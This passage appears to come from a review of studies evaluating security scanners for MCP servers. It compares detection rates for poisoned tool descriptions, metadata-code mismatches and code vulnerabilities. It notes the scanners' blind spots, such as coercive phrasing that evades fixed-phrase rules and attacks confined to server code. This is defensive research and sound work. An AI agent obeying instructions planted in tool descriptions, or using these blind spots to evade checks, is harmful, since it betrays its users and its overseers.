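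Both figures understate the scanner's accuracy. Of the 82 attacks, 52 changed only the server's code, so no scanner that reads only metadata could have detected them. In some of the "other" sessions, the agent never used the tampered tool, and if the scanner correctly flagged a poisoned description in one of these, the researchers counted it as a false alarm. But the scanner also missed attacks that phrased coercive demands differently, because its rule for coercive wording matched only set phrases.

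King and colleagues' own detectors did much better, with the best catching 98.1 percent of attacks at a false-positive rate of 2.6 percent. But they were trained on other sessions from the same collection. They also use records of what happened during a session, so they can't vet a server before anyone runs it.

### Tests on other tasks

In their test of DCIChecker, Shi and colleagues also ran two MCP security scanners on the 197 real tools whose metadata didn't match their code. Agent Scan flagged 50 and MCP-Shield flagged 21. These counts are weak evidence of how well either scanner detects poisoning, because a mismatched description usually contains no planted instruction. A perfect poisoning scanner could have flagged almost none of the 197. The study also gives no false-positive counts for the two scanners. But both scanners missed most of the mismatches, so a clean result from either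 one is poor evidence that a description is true.

Two other studies tested whether scanners find vulnerabilities in code. In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) report that their program had no false positives and missed 7.7 percent of vulnerabilities, while two existing tools had false-positive rates of 24.6 and 43.1 percent and missed well over half. VIPER-MCP had no false positives largely because it reports a vulnerability only after producing a prompt that exploits it.

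In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their program, SCAN-MCP, with four alternatives on 100 servers. They tried to reproduce each reported vulnerability on an isolated machine and counted it as confirmed only if the predicted effect occurred.

| Scanner | Reports | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 191 | 70 | 37% |
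| Cisco mcp-scanner | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Language model alone | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 83% |

SCAN-MCP's high precision comes partly from filters that also discard real vulnerabilities. Without them, it made 519 reports, of which the researchers confirmed 168.

In this comparison, Cisco's scanner instead ran in a mode that uses a model to check whether each tool's code matches its description, which is close to what DCIChecker does. Shi and colleagues report mismatches in 9.93 percent of Python tools. At that rate, about 75 of the 754 tools on the 100 servers would have metadata that didn't match their code, but the scanner reported only two problems, both false alarms. It may be designed to ignore harmless mismatches, but it probably missed some serious ones too.

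In all of these comparisons except *When MCP Servers Attack*, the researchers who graded the scanners had also built a rival program. They chose the task, the sample and the definition of success, usually to match what their own program was designed to find. The numbers may still be correct, but they are a poor basis for ranking scanners for planted instructions.

### How far scanners agree

Chen, An and colleagues (2026) studied existing scanners in *Rethinking MCP Security*. They collected 64,611 different MCP servers and got more than 37,000 of them running. The scanners rated 96.89 percent of servers as risky, but when the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. Results were also clearly inconsistent between scanners.

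The share of risky servers depends heavily on what a scanner counts as a risk. *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the security company Island had findings above the informational level in 49 percent of 33,563 server builds, about half the rate in the study by Chen and colleagues.

In the data from Zha and colleagues, the scanners SCAN-MCP and AI-Infra-Guard together found 148 confirmed vulnerabilities that involved a single tool. Both found 27 of these, SCAN-MCP alone found 78, and AI-Infra-Guard alone found 43. SCAN-MCP, the more precise of the two, therefore missed at least 29 percent of the confirmed single-tool vulnerabilities. An auditor who ran both scanners would find many more problems, but would also have to check over 300 reports.

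Models can disagree just as much when they judge the same reports. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an agent using Google's Gemini flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities in about 19,000 servers. A second agent using the same model reviewed the list and kept just over 15,000. An agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed a random sample of 2,287 and upheld only 438, or 19 percent. The two reviewers had somewhat different instructions, so the difference in models may not explain the whole gap. But agreement between two copies of one model is weak evidence that a warning is right, and the same probably applies when models judge planted text.
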